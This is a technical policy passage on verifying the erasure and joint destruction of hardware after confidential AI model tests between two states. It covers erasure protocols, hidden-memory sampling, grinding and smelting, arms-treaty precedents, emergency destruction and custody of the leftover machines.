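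Both states need convincing, and the simplest way is to run the proof twice, with each state supplying the random data once. A state can generate the data from a secret 32-byte seed with a strong cipher and regenerate it for the comparison, instead of bringing a disk full of random numbers. This works only if the machine never has access to the seed, because it could otherwise recreate the entire stream on demand and keep nearly all its old data.

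### Later protocols

Sending a stream as large as the memory is slow over a poor connection, so later researchers looked for ways to have the device generate the data that fills its memory. In a 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, the verifier sends only a short random seed. The device uses it to calculate a long series of labels, each a hash of earlier ones. The verifier then asks for some of the labels and allows very little time to answer. A device that has deleted a label to keep old data has to recalculate it, and misses the deadline. Karvelas and Kiayias published a faster version in 2014, and Karame and Li published a more efficient version of the streaming method in 2015.

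All these protocols assume that nobody helps the device during the proof. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) assumed only that any helper is farther from the verifier than the device is. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and times each answer, so an answer from a distant helper arrives too late. They designed three protocols, one with a random stream and two with labels, and proved a limit on the chance that cheating succeeds in each.

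Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven protocols on the same devices for the first time. They used three microcontrollers, the small chips that run household gadgets, and a laptop that acted as verifier over Bluetooth. The times below are for the fastest chip, with the best hash function for each protocol.

| Protocol | What the verifier sends | Share of memory erased | Formal proof | Time for 8 KB |
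|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Full stream | All | No | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Seed | All | Yes | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Seed | 1/32 | Yes | 1.3 s |
| Karame and Li | Full stream | All | No | 23.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, stream | Full stream | 90% | Yes | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, labels | Seed | 90% | Yes | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, faster labels | Seed | 90% | Yes | 7.2 s |

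The fastest protocol has the weakest guarantee. The proof by Karvelas and Kiayias guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of a device's memory, though an honest device may well fill more. On an accelerator with 288 GB of HBM, that is 9 GB, so up to 279 GB of old data could remain, more than a quarter of the model in the example.

The 90% in the last three rows comes from the number of timed questions, which Gil-Pons and colleagues set at 71. If a device has kept old data in 10% of its blocks, the probability that it answers 71 random questions correctly is about 0.9^71, or 0.06%. Guaranteeing 99% with similar confidence would take nearly 700 questions. They considered that inefficient, which is true over Bluetooth, but the extra time would hardly matter to two governments using a cable.

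Random checks are still a poor way to look for small secrets. The table shows how many 32-byte blocks of a 288 GB memory a verifier would have to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one that holds old data.

| Old data left behind | Share of the memory | Blocks to check |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator's part of the weights (31 GB) | 11% | 27 |
| All the test items (8 MB) | 0.003% | 108,000 |
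| One key (32 bytes) | 0.00000001% | 8.6 billion |

Checking for the test items takes under two minutes at one millisecond per question, but checking for a key means reading 95% of the memory. The verifier might as well ask for the whole memory, or for a keyed hash of it.

### From microcontrollers to accelerators

The most that Gil-Pons and colleagues erased was 8 KB, enough to hold two of the 2,000 test items. Some of their results would not carry over to an accelerator. For example, the work in the protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues grows with the square of the memory. The protocol took 1.7 seconds to fill 8 KB, so a processor a million times faster would take more than 60 years to fill 288 GB.

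Streaming scales much better because the time grows only in proportion to the memory. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Specs* (2025) lists 288 GB of HBM for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest accelerator. A common data-center link carries 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second, so filling the HBM takes

288 GB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 6 seconds.

The 32 accelerators in the example have 80 GB of memory each, or 2.56 TB in all. If each of the four servers also has 2 TB of working memory, the total is about 10.6 TB, which a single link could fill in three and a half minutes. Gil-Pons and colleagues likewise recommend the streaming protocols for large memories when communication is easy.

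The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested the label method of Bursuc and colleagues on computers larger than microcontrollers. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports experiments on a Raspberry Pi and on a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators. On the Pi, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. samdorey estimates from measurements on the H200 server that wiping the memory of one compute tray of a GB200, a larger NVIDIA system, would take about 43 minutes, not counting its drives.

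Amodo chose labels over streaming because it is designing for whole data centers, where a rack with 500 TB of memory and storage would need two to three hours of streaming over one link. Labels require a great deal of calculation. In a first version, filling 130 GiB required calculating about 2,000 times as many labels as the memory could hold, because most labels are too easy to recalculate and the device has to discard them. That would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into many small sections cut the time to minutes.

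The label method also depends on how fast a cheating machine can calculate. Amodo allows one millisecond per answer, in which the server's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes, and arranges the labels so that replacing a missing one takes at least 65,536. A hidden chip twice as fast as the declared processor could replace the label in time. A random stream doesn't have this weakness, because no amount of computing power can recreate missing random bits. For four servers in one room, streaming seems the better choice.

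Drives are much slower to fill. samdorey's test drive was rated at 4,000 MB a second but averaged 160 MiB a second over a full terabyte. At that speed, a 1.92 TB system drive would take more than three hours to fill, and the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours.

A single wrong bit makes the comparison fail, and a 288 GB memory has 2.3 trillion bits, so the parties should expect an occasional false alarm. When one occurs, they should repeat the proof with new random data rather than allow a certain number of errors. If a machine stores a 256-bit key in place of part of the stream, about half the bits match by chance, so the key causes only about 128 errors and could fall within such an allowance. A stray fault will probably not recur, and if one does, the engineers will have a particular chip to examine.

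### What a passed proof leaves open

The 2^(−*s*) limit holds only if the device gets no outside help. A machine with a network connection could forward the random stream to another computer, keep its old data, and fetch the stream when the verifier asked for it. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, notes that earlier researchers relied on radio jamming to prevent this, although attackers can get around jamming and it may be illegal on some frequencies.

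Two governments can use stronger measures, unplugging every cable except the verifier's and the power cables and putting the servers in a metal cage. Timing alone would not be enough over an ordinary network. In one millisecond, a signal can travel about 100 km through optical fiber and back. To exclude a helper machine 10 meters away, the verifier would have to notice a delay of about a tenth of a microsecond, roughly the time DRAM takes to respond. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* states that, to its author's knowledge, nobody has shown that a timing probe on a network can tell one server's DRAM from another's.

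An accelerator could also hide data on other machines in the room. If the operators wiped the 32 accelerators one after another, the first could send its 31 GB of weights to the second while its own memory was being filled, and take them back afterwards. samdorey therefore insists on filling all the memory in a system before asking any questions. That includes the servers' working memory and drives, and the memory in network switches. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the switches' memory, but unplugging them solves the problem for a small test.

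The program that receives the stream and answers the questions also takes up memory, and it can't overwrite itself. Gil-Pons and colleagues fit the code for one protocol into 274 bytes, not counting its hash function, but that is still enough space for eight keys. samdorey expects a full server to have less than 1 GiB that the program cannot wipe, though 1 GiB would hold 134 copies of the test items.

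For working memory and HBM, cutting the power afterwards clears this remainder. The proof would replace the plain overwrite at the start of the shutdown procedure, and the hour or day without power would clear the program, the caches and any undeclared volatile memory.

Neither step is enough for a drive, because it can pass the proof with old data intact in its spare capacity. More generally, a device with *h* bits of memory that the verifier doesn't know about can keep *h* old bits and pass every time.

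These protocols also do not try to stop a laboratory from recovering erased data. Bursuc and colleagues write that a proof of secure erasure is not a data-erasure tool, and Gil-Pons and colleagues likewise exclude protection against forensic recovery from their goals. Both groups wanted to remove malware, which is harmless once the device can no longer run it. Faint physical traces of old values would not matter for that purpose, but they might matter to a state that has to give up the hardware for good.

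### Hidden memory

After a proof of erasure and a long power cut, a secret can survive in an accelerator only in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, or in volatile memory with a hidden battery. The inventory lists the non-volatile memory in the firmware chip and the fuses. The remaining worry is undeclared non-volatile memory, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, enough for the entire model.

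Someone could solder an extra memory chip to a circuit board, or hide one inside another component's package. A chip could also have more capacity than its label indicates. To be useful, hidden memory would need a connection to the circuits that carry the secrets, so inspectors can look for wires as well as chips.

X-raying is the natural first step because it leaves the hardware usable, so the parties can X-ray every board. Electronics manufacturers already use X-ray machines to check solder joints under chips. The images clearly show metal, including the connections to an extra chip. Inspectors can compare these images with images of the spare server they took apart for the inventory. This should work well for finding an added flash chip with its own connections, but less well for finding anything under thick copper or a few extra storage cells inside a large processor.

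A laboratory has to dismantle the chips to look inside them, and even then it may miss tampering. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits, and the change was almost impossible to see with an electron microscope. The paper also quotes a review of three decades of work on trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

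Checking a chip for hidden storage is easier than proving that it is free of all sabotage. Storing 31 GB takes hundreds of billions of bits, and adjusting existing transistors would not provide that much extra space. But a few hundred additional fuses among the legitimate ones would be enough to store a 256-bit key.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a way to check an accelerator without dismantling it. The verifier gives the untrusted accelerator tasks that load its HBM heavily and looks for recognizable patterns in its behavior. This might reveal that the main memory differs from its specification, but a separate flash chip that stayed idle during the measurement would probably not affect the result.

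### Opening boards at random

Dismantling an accelerator destroys it, so the parties would open only a sample. They should choose the sample jointly and at random, using the same kind of coin flip that produces random numbers for the record, and only after the supplier has delivered all the boards. Otherwise the supplier could make sure that the sample was clean.

Suppose that *m* of the 32 accelerators contain hidden memory and the inspectors open *k*. The altered boards all escape if every one of them is among the 32 − *k* that stay closed. The first has a chance of (32 − *k*)/32 of being there, the next (31 − *k*)/31, and so on, so the chance of a miss is

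(32 − *k*)/32 × (31 − *k*)/31 × ... , with *m* factors in all.

With 16 opened, one altered board escapes half the time. Four altered boards all escape with a probability of

16/32 × 15/31 × 14/30 × 13/29 ≈ 5%.

| Accelerators opened | One altered | Two altered | Four altered | Eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 56% | 30% | 7% |
| 16 | 50% | 24% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 24 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

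These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes hidden memory whenever it opens an altered board. If it recognizes hidden memory only half the time and opens 16 boards, its chance of missing a single altered board rises from 50% to 75%, and its chance of missing all four altered boards rises from 5% to 31%.

If one board has been altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of boards that the inspectors destroy. A 50% chance requires destroying 16 accelerators, half the computing power in the example. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is $480,000, before the cost of a laboratory that can take apart 16 processors and their HBM. Because the inspection destroys the boards it shows to be clean, the custodian takes home only boards that nobody has opened.

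The parties could instead sample before the test by buying 64 accelerators, opening 32 and using the rest. This takes twice as many boards for the same 50% chance, but the opened boards have never held a secret, so each state can study its share at home with its own equipment. The parties would have to guard the remaining boards from then on, because the sample would not reveal a chip that someone added to them later.

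How well the sampling protects a state depends on which secret it wants to protect. Each accelerator holds a thirty-second of the weights, so if each hidden memory could store only one accelerator's share, a rival that wanted half the model would have to alter 16 boards. Opening four boards at random would expose this scheme about 95% of the time. The rival could try to collect the whole model on one board over the network, but that board would need a large hidden memory, which is the kind an X-ray is most likely to reveal.

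The test owner is in a worse position. All its questions fit in 8 MB, so one altered board is enough to store them, and the extra memory could be very small. A 50% risk of exposure might still deter a government that would face serious consequences if caught. But if the test owner wants less than a 5% chance that the altered board is missed, the inspectors have to open 31 of the 32 accelerators.

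## Destroying hardware with both sides watching

A test owner that worries about a single altered board can insist that the two states destroy the hardware, rather than open 31 of the 32 accelerators in a laboratory. Destruction also disposes of any memory that nobody has found. The drives, the firmware chips and the management controllers' cards are destroyed first, because the power cut has already emptied the HBM and the working memory. Drives that failed during the test also need to be destroyed, since a drive that no longer responds can't carry out an erase command but may still hold data.

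### Grinding, burning and melting

In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard define five ways to destroy a storage device. The last two columns of the table are inferred from how flash and fuses store data.

| Method | What it does to the device | Data in flash | Data in fuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred | Cuts or tears it into small particles | Stays in each piece | Stays in each piece |
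| Pulverize | Crushes or grinds it to powder | Stays in the grains, but in tiny amounts | Mostly broken up |
| Disintegrate | Breaks or dissolves it until little is recognizable | Depends on particle size; acid can remove it | Depends on particle size; acid can remove it |
| Incinerate | Burns it to ash | Leaks away in the heat | May survive |
| Melt | Turns it to liquid | Gone | Gone |

The draft says to avoid shredding and pulverizing "for anything but the lowest security categories of data", because storage keeps getting denser and its materials harder. The final guidelines keep this warning, according to Connolly and BitRaser.

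The NSA manual of February 2026 accepts disintegrators for flash. Like shredders, they cut and grind, so two governments could easily argue over whether a particular machine is an approved disintegrator or a discouraged shredder. Their agreement should name the machine and the largest particle size it may produce.

The manual's other method for flash, burning above 500 °C, works because heat frees the trapped charge. Engineers estimate how much faster the charge leaks at a higher temperature with the formula

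speed-up = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy needed to free the charge, about 1.1 electronvolts in typical flash. Going from 40 °C to 500 °C speeds up the leak about 35 billion times. Charge that would last ten years in a warm drive would be gone in a hundredth of a second. The formula is unreliable so far outside its normal range, but the margin is enormous. The chips do have to heat all the way through, so they should go into the furnace loose, not inside a metal drive case.

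Fuses are harder to destroy because they store data as a lasting change in the material of the chip. Silicon melts at about 1,410 °C, so a processor can come out of a 500 °C incinerator with its fuses in place. A laboratory could then try to read them with an electron microscope. In the manual's 2014 edition, the NSA (2014) required incinerators to reduce solid-state memory to ash, which silicon doesn't become at such temperatures, but the 2026 edition gives only the temperature. If the parties destroy the processors, they should grind up what the incinerator leaves or send it to a copper smelter. Smelters that recycle circuit boards run at roughly 1,200 °C, and the silicon ends up in the slag.

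The site's cameras and network recorders may contain hard disks, which the NSA requires to be heated above 670 °C. It requires 650 °C for magnetic tape and 600 °C for optical disks, so a single furnace above 670 °C would be hot enough for everything on the inventory. The NSA also warns that hard disks and solid-state drives can look identical, and that some hard disks contain flash memory.

### Bent, drilled and shot drives

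A drive is easy to break without harming most of its data. The data is in several memory packages on a circuit board, and a drill or bullet has to hit every one to destroy all the data. Suppose a 1.92 TB drive has eight packages of 240 GB. A bullet through one package leaves the other seven, with 1.68 TB. Because drives usually spread files across their packages, those seven would hold about seven-eighths of the model. Someone could unsolder and read them with a device like the one Wei and colleagues built for about $1,000. Bending a drive may crack the board and the solder joints but leave the chips whole.

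Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in their draft that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a device doesn't count as destroying it, because parts may remain that an advanced laboratory can read. BitRaser reports that the final text contains the same warning.

### Why 2 mm is too large

The NSA's 2014 manual called for disintegrating solid-state memory into particles with a nominal edge length of 2 mm. The 2026 manual keeps 2 mm for magnetic tape but gives no size for solid-state memory, and refers readers to a list of evaluated machines. Many people may still think of 2 mm as the standard, so it is useful to know how much data a particle of that size can hold.

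Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia's new 10th gen 332-layer 4.8 GB/s 3D NAND flash* lists recent flash chips from several manufacturers, most of them with 17 to 23 gigabits per square millimeter. At 20 gigabits, a 2 mm square holds

4 mm² × 20 Gb/mm² = 80 Gb = 10 GB.

The record density is higher, at 37.6 gigabits per square millimeter, which Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) reports for a chip that the company developed with Sandisk. In August 2026, Kioxia (2026) was still preparing this generation for sale, so drives in a test held today would have the lower density.

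| | 20 Gb/mm² | 37.6 Gb/mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a 2 mm square | 10 GB | 18.8 GB |
| Copies of the test items it can hold | 1,250 | 2,350 |
| Squares needed for the full weights | 100 | 54 |
| Side of a square that just holds the test items | 0.057 mm | 0.041 mm |

A particle can also contain pieces of more than one chip, because manufacturers stack chips inside a package, often 16 high, to save space. A 2 mm particle containing a piece of all 16 could hold 160 GB at the lower density, and seven such particles could hold the weights.

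When the NSA issued the older manual in 2014, flash held very roughly 1 gigabit per square millimeter. A particle of the approved 2 mm size could therefore hold 0.5 GB, or about 60 copies of the test items, so the protection came from the difficulty of reading it.

Recovering data from a fragment is difficult. A whole chip has circuits that select a cell and measure its charge, but a fragment has lost most of that wiring. Drives also scramble data before storing it and add error-correcting codes, which work on blocks that the grinder may have split. In 2016, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods read flash cells with an electron microscope, without using the chip's own circuits. Those cells came from old microcontrollers and were much larger than the cells in current drives, which are also stacked hundreds of layers deep. No one seems to have published a recovery of files from ground-up modern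 flash, but a state laboratory that could do it would have no reason to say so.

Finer grinding helps only to a point. To ensure that no grain could hold all the test items, the machine would have to produce grains smaller than about 0.05 mm, finer than most human hair. Even a grain that small could hold a whole question, because a 4 KB question fits in a square about a thousandth of a millimeter across.

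The parties should therefore erase first and destroy afterwards. If erasure works, the fragments contain nothing worth reading, whatever their size. Destruction deals with data the erase command may have missed, such as data in retired blocks or on a hidden chip. If erasure silently fails on one drive in 20, and a laboratory could read ground-up flash in one case in 10, the secret could be recovered from one drive in 200, provided the failures are unrelated. Erasing first also means that someone who steals a drive on its way to the grinder probably gets an empty one.

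### What arms treaties require

Rival states have watched each other destroy weapons before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty's elimination protocol required workers to cut a cruise missile's airframe in two lengthwise, and to cut the launching equipment at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together.

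Under the protocol, inspectors also recorded the type and number of the items before the work began, and could ask to see inside a missile's launch canister. Before the owner burned a rocket stage, an inspector had to confirm that it carried no data-collecting instruments, then watch it continuously until the burning was complete. Both sides confirmed the result in writing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets each state choose how to destroy its chemical weapons but bans dumping them in water, burying them on land or burning them in open pits. States may destroy them only at designated facilities that inspectors can verify. Inspectors confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons beforehand and their destruction afterwards. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total of more than 72,000 tonnes.

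A confidential test can borrow the treaties' counting, continuous observation and joint signature, but destroying the hardware is harder in one respect. The INF protocol was meant to get rid of missiles, so it allowed the owner to protect its secrets by removing the nuclear device and guidance elements before the missile reached the elimination site. After a confidential test, the two states have to destroy the parts that contain the secrets.

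Debris from memory chips is also less useful as evidence than debris from bombers. Under the 1991 START treaty, the owner left cut-up bombers in the open for satellites to see. BitRaser says the final NIST guidelines likewise call for inspecting the remnants after destruction. But a close inspection of memory chips might itself be an attempt to read the data, so both sides should examine the debris together, with a sieve and a magnifying glass, and neither should take a sample home.

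### A joint procedure

The two sides should destroy the hardware at the test site if possible, because trucking it to a distant furnace gives someone a chance to swap or steal a part. A grinder fits in an ordinary room. The ground-up remains, which are much harder to exploit, can then go to a furnace or smelter under escort.

1. **Match.** Both sides compare each part's serial number, photographs and X-ray image with the inventory, and check the seals that each side applied at shutdown. Only then do they remove the labels. The NSA manual requires the removal of labels and markings that indicate previous use.
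2. **Erase.** If any drive, key or firmware chip has not yet gone through the erasing procedure, it does so now. Both sides then fill each working drive with new random data, which they will use to identify it later.
3. **Remove.** Technicians take out the batteries, which could catch fire in the grinder, and then the drives, management cards and firmware chips. They place the parts on a tray in numbered positions.
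4. **Weigh.** Each side weighs every part on its own scale.
5. **Destroy.** The operators grind the parts together with similar parts that have never held secrets, and pass the debris through a sieve. Anything too large goes back into the machine.
6. **Weigh again.** Both sides weigh the debris, including what they clean out of the grinder.
7. **Burn or melt.** Staff from both sides take the debris to the furnace in a container that both have sealed, and stay until it has cooled.
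8. **Record and sign.** Each side keeps a signed copy of the record and a video of the work.

The NSA says to sanitize in bulk when feasible and to mix the debris. Mixing adds work for anyone trying to read the fragments. A drive with 2 TB of flash at 20 gigabits per square millimeter contains about 800 mm² of memory, enough for 200 fragments measuring 2 mm on each side. If the operators add 99 similar drives, a laboratory has to search about 20,000 fragments for those 200. The extra drives should contain random data, because a laboratory could otherwise recognize blank fragments and set them aside.

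The parties could base their record of the destruction on NIST's certificate of sanitization. According to BitRaser, the certificate's main fields include the manufacturer, model and serial number, the tool and its version, the method, how staff verified the result, and the names and signatures of those responsible. A certificate for two states would need signatures from both, as well as seal numbers, physical weights and the destination of the residue.

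Neither state should take all the residue, because it could then spend years studying it. Splitting the residue evenly is not much better, since half the fragments would still have enough storage capacity to hold all the test items many times over. The simplest solution is to have a smelter turn the debris into metal and slag. It then no longer matters who owns the remains, and the smelter can sell the metal.

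### Swapped parts and other ways to cheat

Each step gives a dishonest party an opportunity. The table lists the most obvious ones.

| Step | How to cheat | How it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Substitute a dummy with a copied label | The X-ray image or the stored random data is wrong |
| Erase | Use a drive that falsely reports success | It may not show, but the drive still goes into the grinder |
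| Remove | Pocket a chip while unsoldering it | A position on the tray is empty |
| Weigh | Rig the scale | The other side's scale disagrees |
| Destroy | Build a pocket into the grinder that catches whole chips | Both sides find it when they take the machine apart |
| Burn | Keep the furnace too cool | A small aluminum disk in the furnace has not melted at 660 °C |
| Handle the residue | Keep some of the debris | The container weighs less at the furnace |

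Weighing the hardware before and after destruction would reveal a missing drive, but it could miss a small part. A flash package weighs only about a gram and a small firmware chip perhaps a tenth of that, while a batch of 100 drives could easily lose several grams as dust. Burning changes the weight much more, because plastic burns away and some metals take up oxygen. For small parts, counting them on the tray is a better check, and a camera should stay on the tray until the parts go into the grinder.

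Swapping a part beforehand is the most dangerous trick, because the parties could then follow every later step correctly and still destroy the wrong object. A serial number is poor protection, since anyone can print a label and a rigged drive can report any number. The best defense is the INF rule on continuous observation. If both sides watch the parts from shutdown to the grinder, nobody has a chance to swap them.

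The random data gives a second check in case someone looked away. Just before a drive goes into the grinder, each side reads a few hundred randomly chosen blocks from it and compares them with its own copy. A dummy drive would pass only if someone had first copied the data onto it. Copying a full drive takes hours, so a few unwatched minutes would not be enough. Failed drives can't be read, so for those the parties have to rely on seals, X-ray images and constant observation.

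If the states also destroy accelerators, they can first have each one sign a fresh random number with its private identity key, which a dummy without that key could not do. The manufacturer might have put the same key into two chips, so a suspicious state should also compare microscope photographs of the package. The fine grain of the molded resin and the small scratches on the metal are very hard to copy.

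A state might fake the destruction of accelerators even if they held no data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty between the United States and China, would prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Someone who destroyed 32 dummy H100s and kept the real ones would have twice the permitted amount, while the official register listed them as scrap.

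If a check fails, the doors should stay shut until the two sides find the original part, which is probably still in the building. Both governments will have agreed in advance on who may search whom.

### When there is no time

The joint procedure could take days. If relations collapse during the test, the host may order everyone out within the hour, or soldiers may enter the room. The NSA manual does not cover emergencies and refers readers to a separate 2008 instruction.

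The best-documented example of what can go wrong began on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged plane landed at a Chinese military airfield on Hainan Island with 24 people on board. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the findings of a joint Navy and NSA inquiry, whose report Edward Snowden took from the NSA.

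The crew had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand. The plane's fire ax was too blunt and short to be much use on equipment. They dropped laptops, stamped on them and bent them over a chair, but none of these methods reliably destroys a hard disk. Someone used a metal case full of cryptographic keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered the keys around the cabin.

The crew threw some material out of a hatch, but 16 cryptographic keys remained on board, along with codebooks, laptops and a large computer for processing intercepted signals. They smashed the screens and controls of the built-in equipment but not the most important parts, the tuners and signal processors. The inquiry treated all the data and software on the two most sensitive portable computers as compromised.

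Two American investigations disagreed about whether the crew had enough time. According to The Intercept, the joint inquiry found that the crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, and considered that plenty. A crew member told the outlet that only about 20 minutes remained once the pilot had decided to land. CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* covers a separate Navy investigation, released in censored form, which said the crew were probably in shock and had "very little time". It found no fault with their performance but called the compromise of undestroyed material "highly probable". Both investigations cited training as a problem. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight emergency destruction drill.

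Erasing and replacing keys went better than smashing equipment. The crew cleared the memories of their voice and data encryption devices before leaving them on the plane. The United States replaced nearly all of that day's keys within 15 hours, but a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users took almost two weeks. Exposed test questions about weapons would be as hard to deal with as the GPS key, or harder, because writing new questions wouldn't make the test owner's rival forget the old ones.

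The inquiry also found that the plane carried many secrets the mission didn't need, including nearly a month of future keys, and that the crew had no complete inventory. The test owner can avoid the first mistake by bringing its questions in stages. If the test lasts 20 days, the owner can load 100 questions each morning and erase them in the evening, so a seizure exposes 5% of the set. The weights owner can't do the same, because the model needs all its weights to run.

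An emergency plan for the site should begin with the fastest steps, erasing the keys and overwriting the HBM, which take seconds. Staff then cut the power, which also destroys the shared storage key. If they have a few more minutes, they can pull out the drives and management cards and grind them, starting with any drive that might hold readable data. Both sides should practice the plan on the spare server before the test.

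### Erasure triggered by tampering

People may freeze or be held at gunpoint, so the fastest steps should also work without them. Some hardware security modules already erase their own keys when someone tries to open them. A thin mesh of wires surrounds the circuit board, and a small battery-powered circuit checks that the mesh is unbroken. Other sensors detect light, unusual voltages and sudden cold. If the mesh breaks or a sensor detects an attack, the circuit wipes the keys from a small volatile memory.

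A server for a confidential test holds readable weights in its HBM, so the alarm would also have to start the overwrite and then cut the power. An intruder could prevent the overwrite by pulling the plug first, so the server needs a backup battery. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts. Running it for ten seconds takes about 28 watt-hours, roughly half of what a laptop battery holds, but the backup battery has to deliver the energy much faster. The parties have to list this battery and the small one in the alarm circuit, and remove both when they cut the power at the end of an ordinary test.

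Sensitive alarms sometimes go off for no good reason. If each of the four servers has a 1% chance of a false alarm per week and the test lasts four weeks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%.

A false alarm is only a nuisance, because both owners have their original files at home and can load them again. The unfinished transcripts are lost, and the program has to repeat that part of the test. Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but an intruder who disabled one sensor could then open the server without triggering the alarm. Since repeating part of the test only takes extra time, it seems better to accept some false alarms.

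Alarms set off on purpose are a bigger problem. A weights owner that expects its model to fail could kick a server to stop the test, and a test owner could do the same to delay its rival's release. The agreement can remove the weights owner's incentive by not counting an interrupted test, so that the model still has to pass one before release. To discourage the test owner, it can limit the number of delays and make a state that causes one pay for the repeat test. Both rules require evidence of what set off the alarm, so the sensors should save their last readings in a separate log, which goes on the inventory like every other memory in the room.

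## Who keeps the machines, and when destruction is worth its price

Most confidential tests would presumably end without an alarm. By then the drives, firmware chips and management cards have gone to the smelter, and four stripped servers remain in the room with their processors, memory modules and 32 accelerators. The memory has passed a proof of erasure and lost power while both sides watched. The accelerators still contain fuses that nobody can erase, and perhaps undiscovered memory, but they make up much of the hardware's value. The two states must decide who takes them, or whether to grind them up as well.

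Whoever takes the machines can search them for leftover data, but also runs a risk, because the rival has had people near the machines for weeks. Those people may have added a radio transmitter or altered some firmware, and these changes might take effect only once the machines are running in the new owner's data center.

### Where the hardware can go

| Who takes the hardware | Who could look for leftovers | Who might receive a tampered machine | Ownership and export |
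|---|---|---|---|
| The host | The host | The host | No export, but the host has to own the machines or buy them |
| The weights owner | The weights owner, for test items and transcripts | The weights owner | Possibly an export license if the machines cross a border |
| The test owner | The test owner, for weights and transcripts | The test owner | The same |
| The vendor | The vendor and its government, for everything | The vendor's next customer | A lease may require the return; crossing a border may need a license |
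| A third party, under seal | The third party, for everything, if it can defeat the seals | Whoever gets the machines in the end | Possibly one license for storage and another for release |
| Nobody, because the machines stay for the next test | Whoever guards the site | Both states, at the next test | No export, but the states need a rule on joint ownership |
| Any of these, after the states destroy the parts with non-volatile memory | The custodian, but only in fuses and hidden memory | The custodian | As for that custodian |

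Leaving everything with the host is the simplest arrangement, but the risk depends on who the host is. A host that owns the weights could search the machines only for test items and transcripts, since it already has the weights. If the test owner hosts, the weights are at risk. A third country could search for both the weights and the test material, and would have less reason to be careful because none of its own secrets are on the machines.

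Returning the machines to the vendor is risky because the vendor is the party best equipped to search them. It knows the functions that its manuals leave out, has tools for diagnosing returned parts, and can sign firmware that its accelerators will accept. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips. A state that shares this concern would be unlikely to want the supplier to have the machines after the test. Since a lease normally obliges the customer to return the equipment, the parties should buy the accelerators outright.

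A third party that only stores the machines needs a locked room but no engineers. The two states then depend on seals or something stronger. Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure that would destroy a chip if it detected tampering. They mean chips running in a data center, but a storage crate built the same way would make a secret search much harder.

Keeping the machines on site for the next test prevents anyone from taking them to a laboratory. This requires a site that both states can guard, and Baker and colleagues list small clusters of this kind among the things that still need to be built. The hardware also sits idle between tests. If machines worth $2 million lose half their value every 24 months, a year of sitting idle costs about $590,000. A permanent center that runs a test every month would lose far less between tests.

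The last row of the table can be combined with any of the others. If destroying and replacing the drives, management cards and firmware chips costs $20,000, including labor, that is 1% of $2 million. Replacing these parts removes nearly every declared place where data could survive a power cut. The new custodian should supply the replacements itself, because it will have to trust them.

### What earlier treaties did with used equipment

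The closest precedent for returning used electronics comes from nuclear testing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It entered into force in 1990 with a protocol on verification. When one state planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could bring sensors, cables and recording computers to the site to measure the explosion's shock wave. The host worried that this equipment might record more than the two states had agreed.

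The protocol addressed this worry before and after the test. The visitors could deliver two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for the test and could examine the other for up to 30 days with no visitors present. For the sensors and cables, the host's staff first mixed the two sets and divided them again at random while the visitors watched. After the explosion, the host could inspect the used equipment alone for another 30 days. It then had to return everything in the same condition, but under the protocol "elimination of information stored in memories" does not count as damage. The host could therefore wipe the visitors' computers before returning them.

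This arrangement suits equipment that may contain only one state's secrets. After a confidential AI test, 30 days alone with the machines would give either state time to search for the other's secret before wiping it, so both have to be present throughout. Other parts of the protocol fit an AI test better. The visitors could leave equipment in the host country for a later test, at a place the host chose and protected, and the host could inspect it again only after its next use. Both sides signed lists of what would stay and go home, and each kept a copy.

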